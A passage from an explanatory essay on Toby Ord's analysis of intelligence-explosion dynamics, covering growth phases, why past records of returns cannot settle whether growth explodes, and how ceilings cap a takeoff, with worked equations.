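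Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Before AI does much of the research, progress is exponential at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by the speed of machines. Finally, growth slows and levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. The return to exponential growth depends on each round improving A by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible. If each round instead added the same amount to A, growth would become linear.

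These phases help with a disagreement in the comments on Harris's summary. Thorstad distinguished there between accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, and accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising. His paper disputes the second. If Ord is right, a takeoff might include only a limited period of accelerating growth, followed by a long period of accelerated growth. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that it would be enough to count as a singularity if the economy grew tenfold within ten years. Steady growth of only 26% a year would achieve that. Ord likewise warns that if AI made all AI research ten times as fast and had no other effect, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

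### What a record of growth cannot show

Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on the returns at every level of A, including levels that nobody has reached. Two technologies could have identical records of accelerating progress up to today, and then the returns to one might collapse while the returns to the other continued as before. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

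The technology with higher measured returns can even be the less explosive one. Suppose one technology progresses at a speed of A·log(A), using natural logarithms, and another at A^1.01. When A is 1,000, a 1% increase in A makes progress about 1.14% faster in the first technology and 1.01% faster in the second. But only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. The first technology's advantage shrinks as A rises, and someone who measured returns only near 1,000 couldn't know this.

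Each historical record in this debate covers a limited range and doesn't show what the returns would be beyond it. Hominid brain volume doubled about 1.7 times, and the chip data cover about 21.5 doublings in density. Past trends can also end, as the acceleration of population growth did once incomes rose. Thorstad had raised a similar objection against Chalmers, but Ord's result also applies to sceptics. Low returns in the past do not prove that returns will stay low, because a new method might raise them.

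Past records still have some value. Ord counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends looking at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times could fall. Companies could report how long their pretraining and reinforcement learning take, which would be easier to measure than intelligence. But if the figures are close to a threshold, ordinary measurement errors will hide which side they are on.

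### Ceilings

Whatever the returns are now, r has to fall below 1 eventually. The highest limit Ord lists is that of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn new facts, can lose a game that favors its opponent, and may be unable to predict a chaotic system. The available matter and energy set a lower limit. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.

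Other limits could apply much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same computer. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never put into words. The first AI in the sequence might have a weakness that its successors can't overcome, or the systems might become too complex to improve easily. Thorstad adds that physical and financial obstacles tend to grow as a technology advances, as they have for chipmakers trying to fit more transistors into the same space.

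A ceiling may be hard to detect until growth gets close to it. A standard equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the proportional growth rate is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling. It is 90% when A is 10% of K, and 50% when A is half of K. Progress could therefore look almost perfectly exponential until one or two doublings before a severe slowdown.

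The lowest ceiling determines how much a takeoff could achieve. In the 17-month example, software improves about 500-fold before growth reaches ten times its starting speed. If the ceiling for current chips were only 100 times today's software quality, progress would level off before reaching that speed. If it were a million times today's quality, software quality could double about 20 times, and the length of each round would matter more than the ceiling for most of those doublings.
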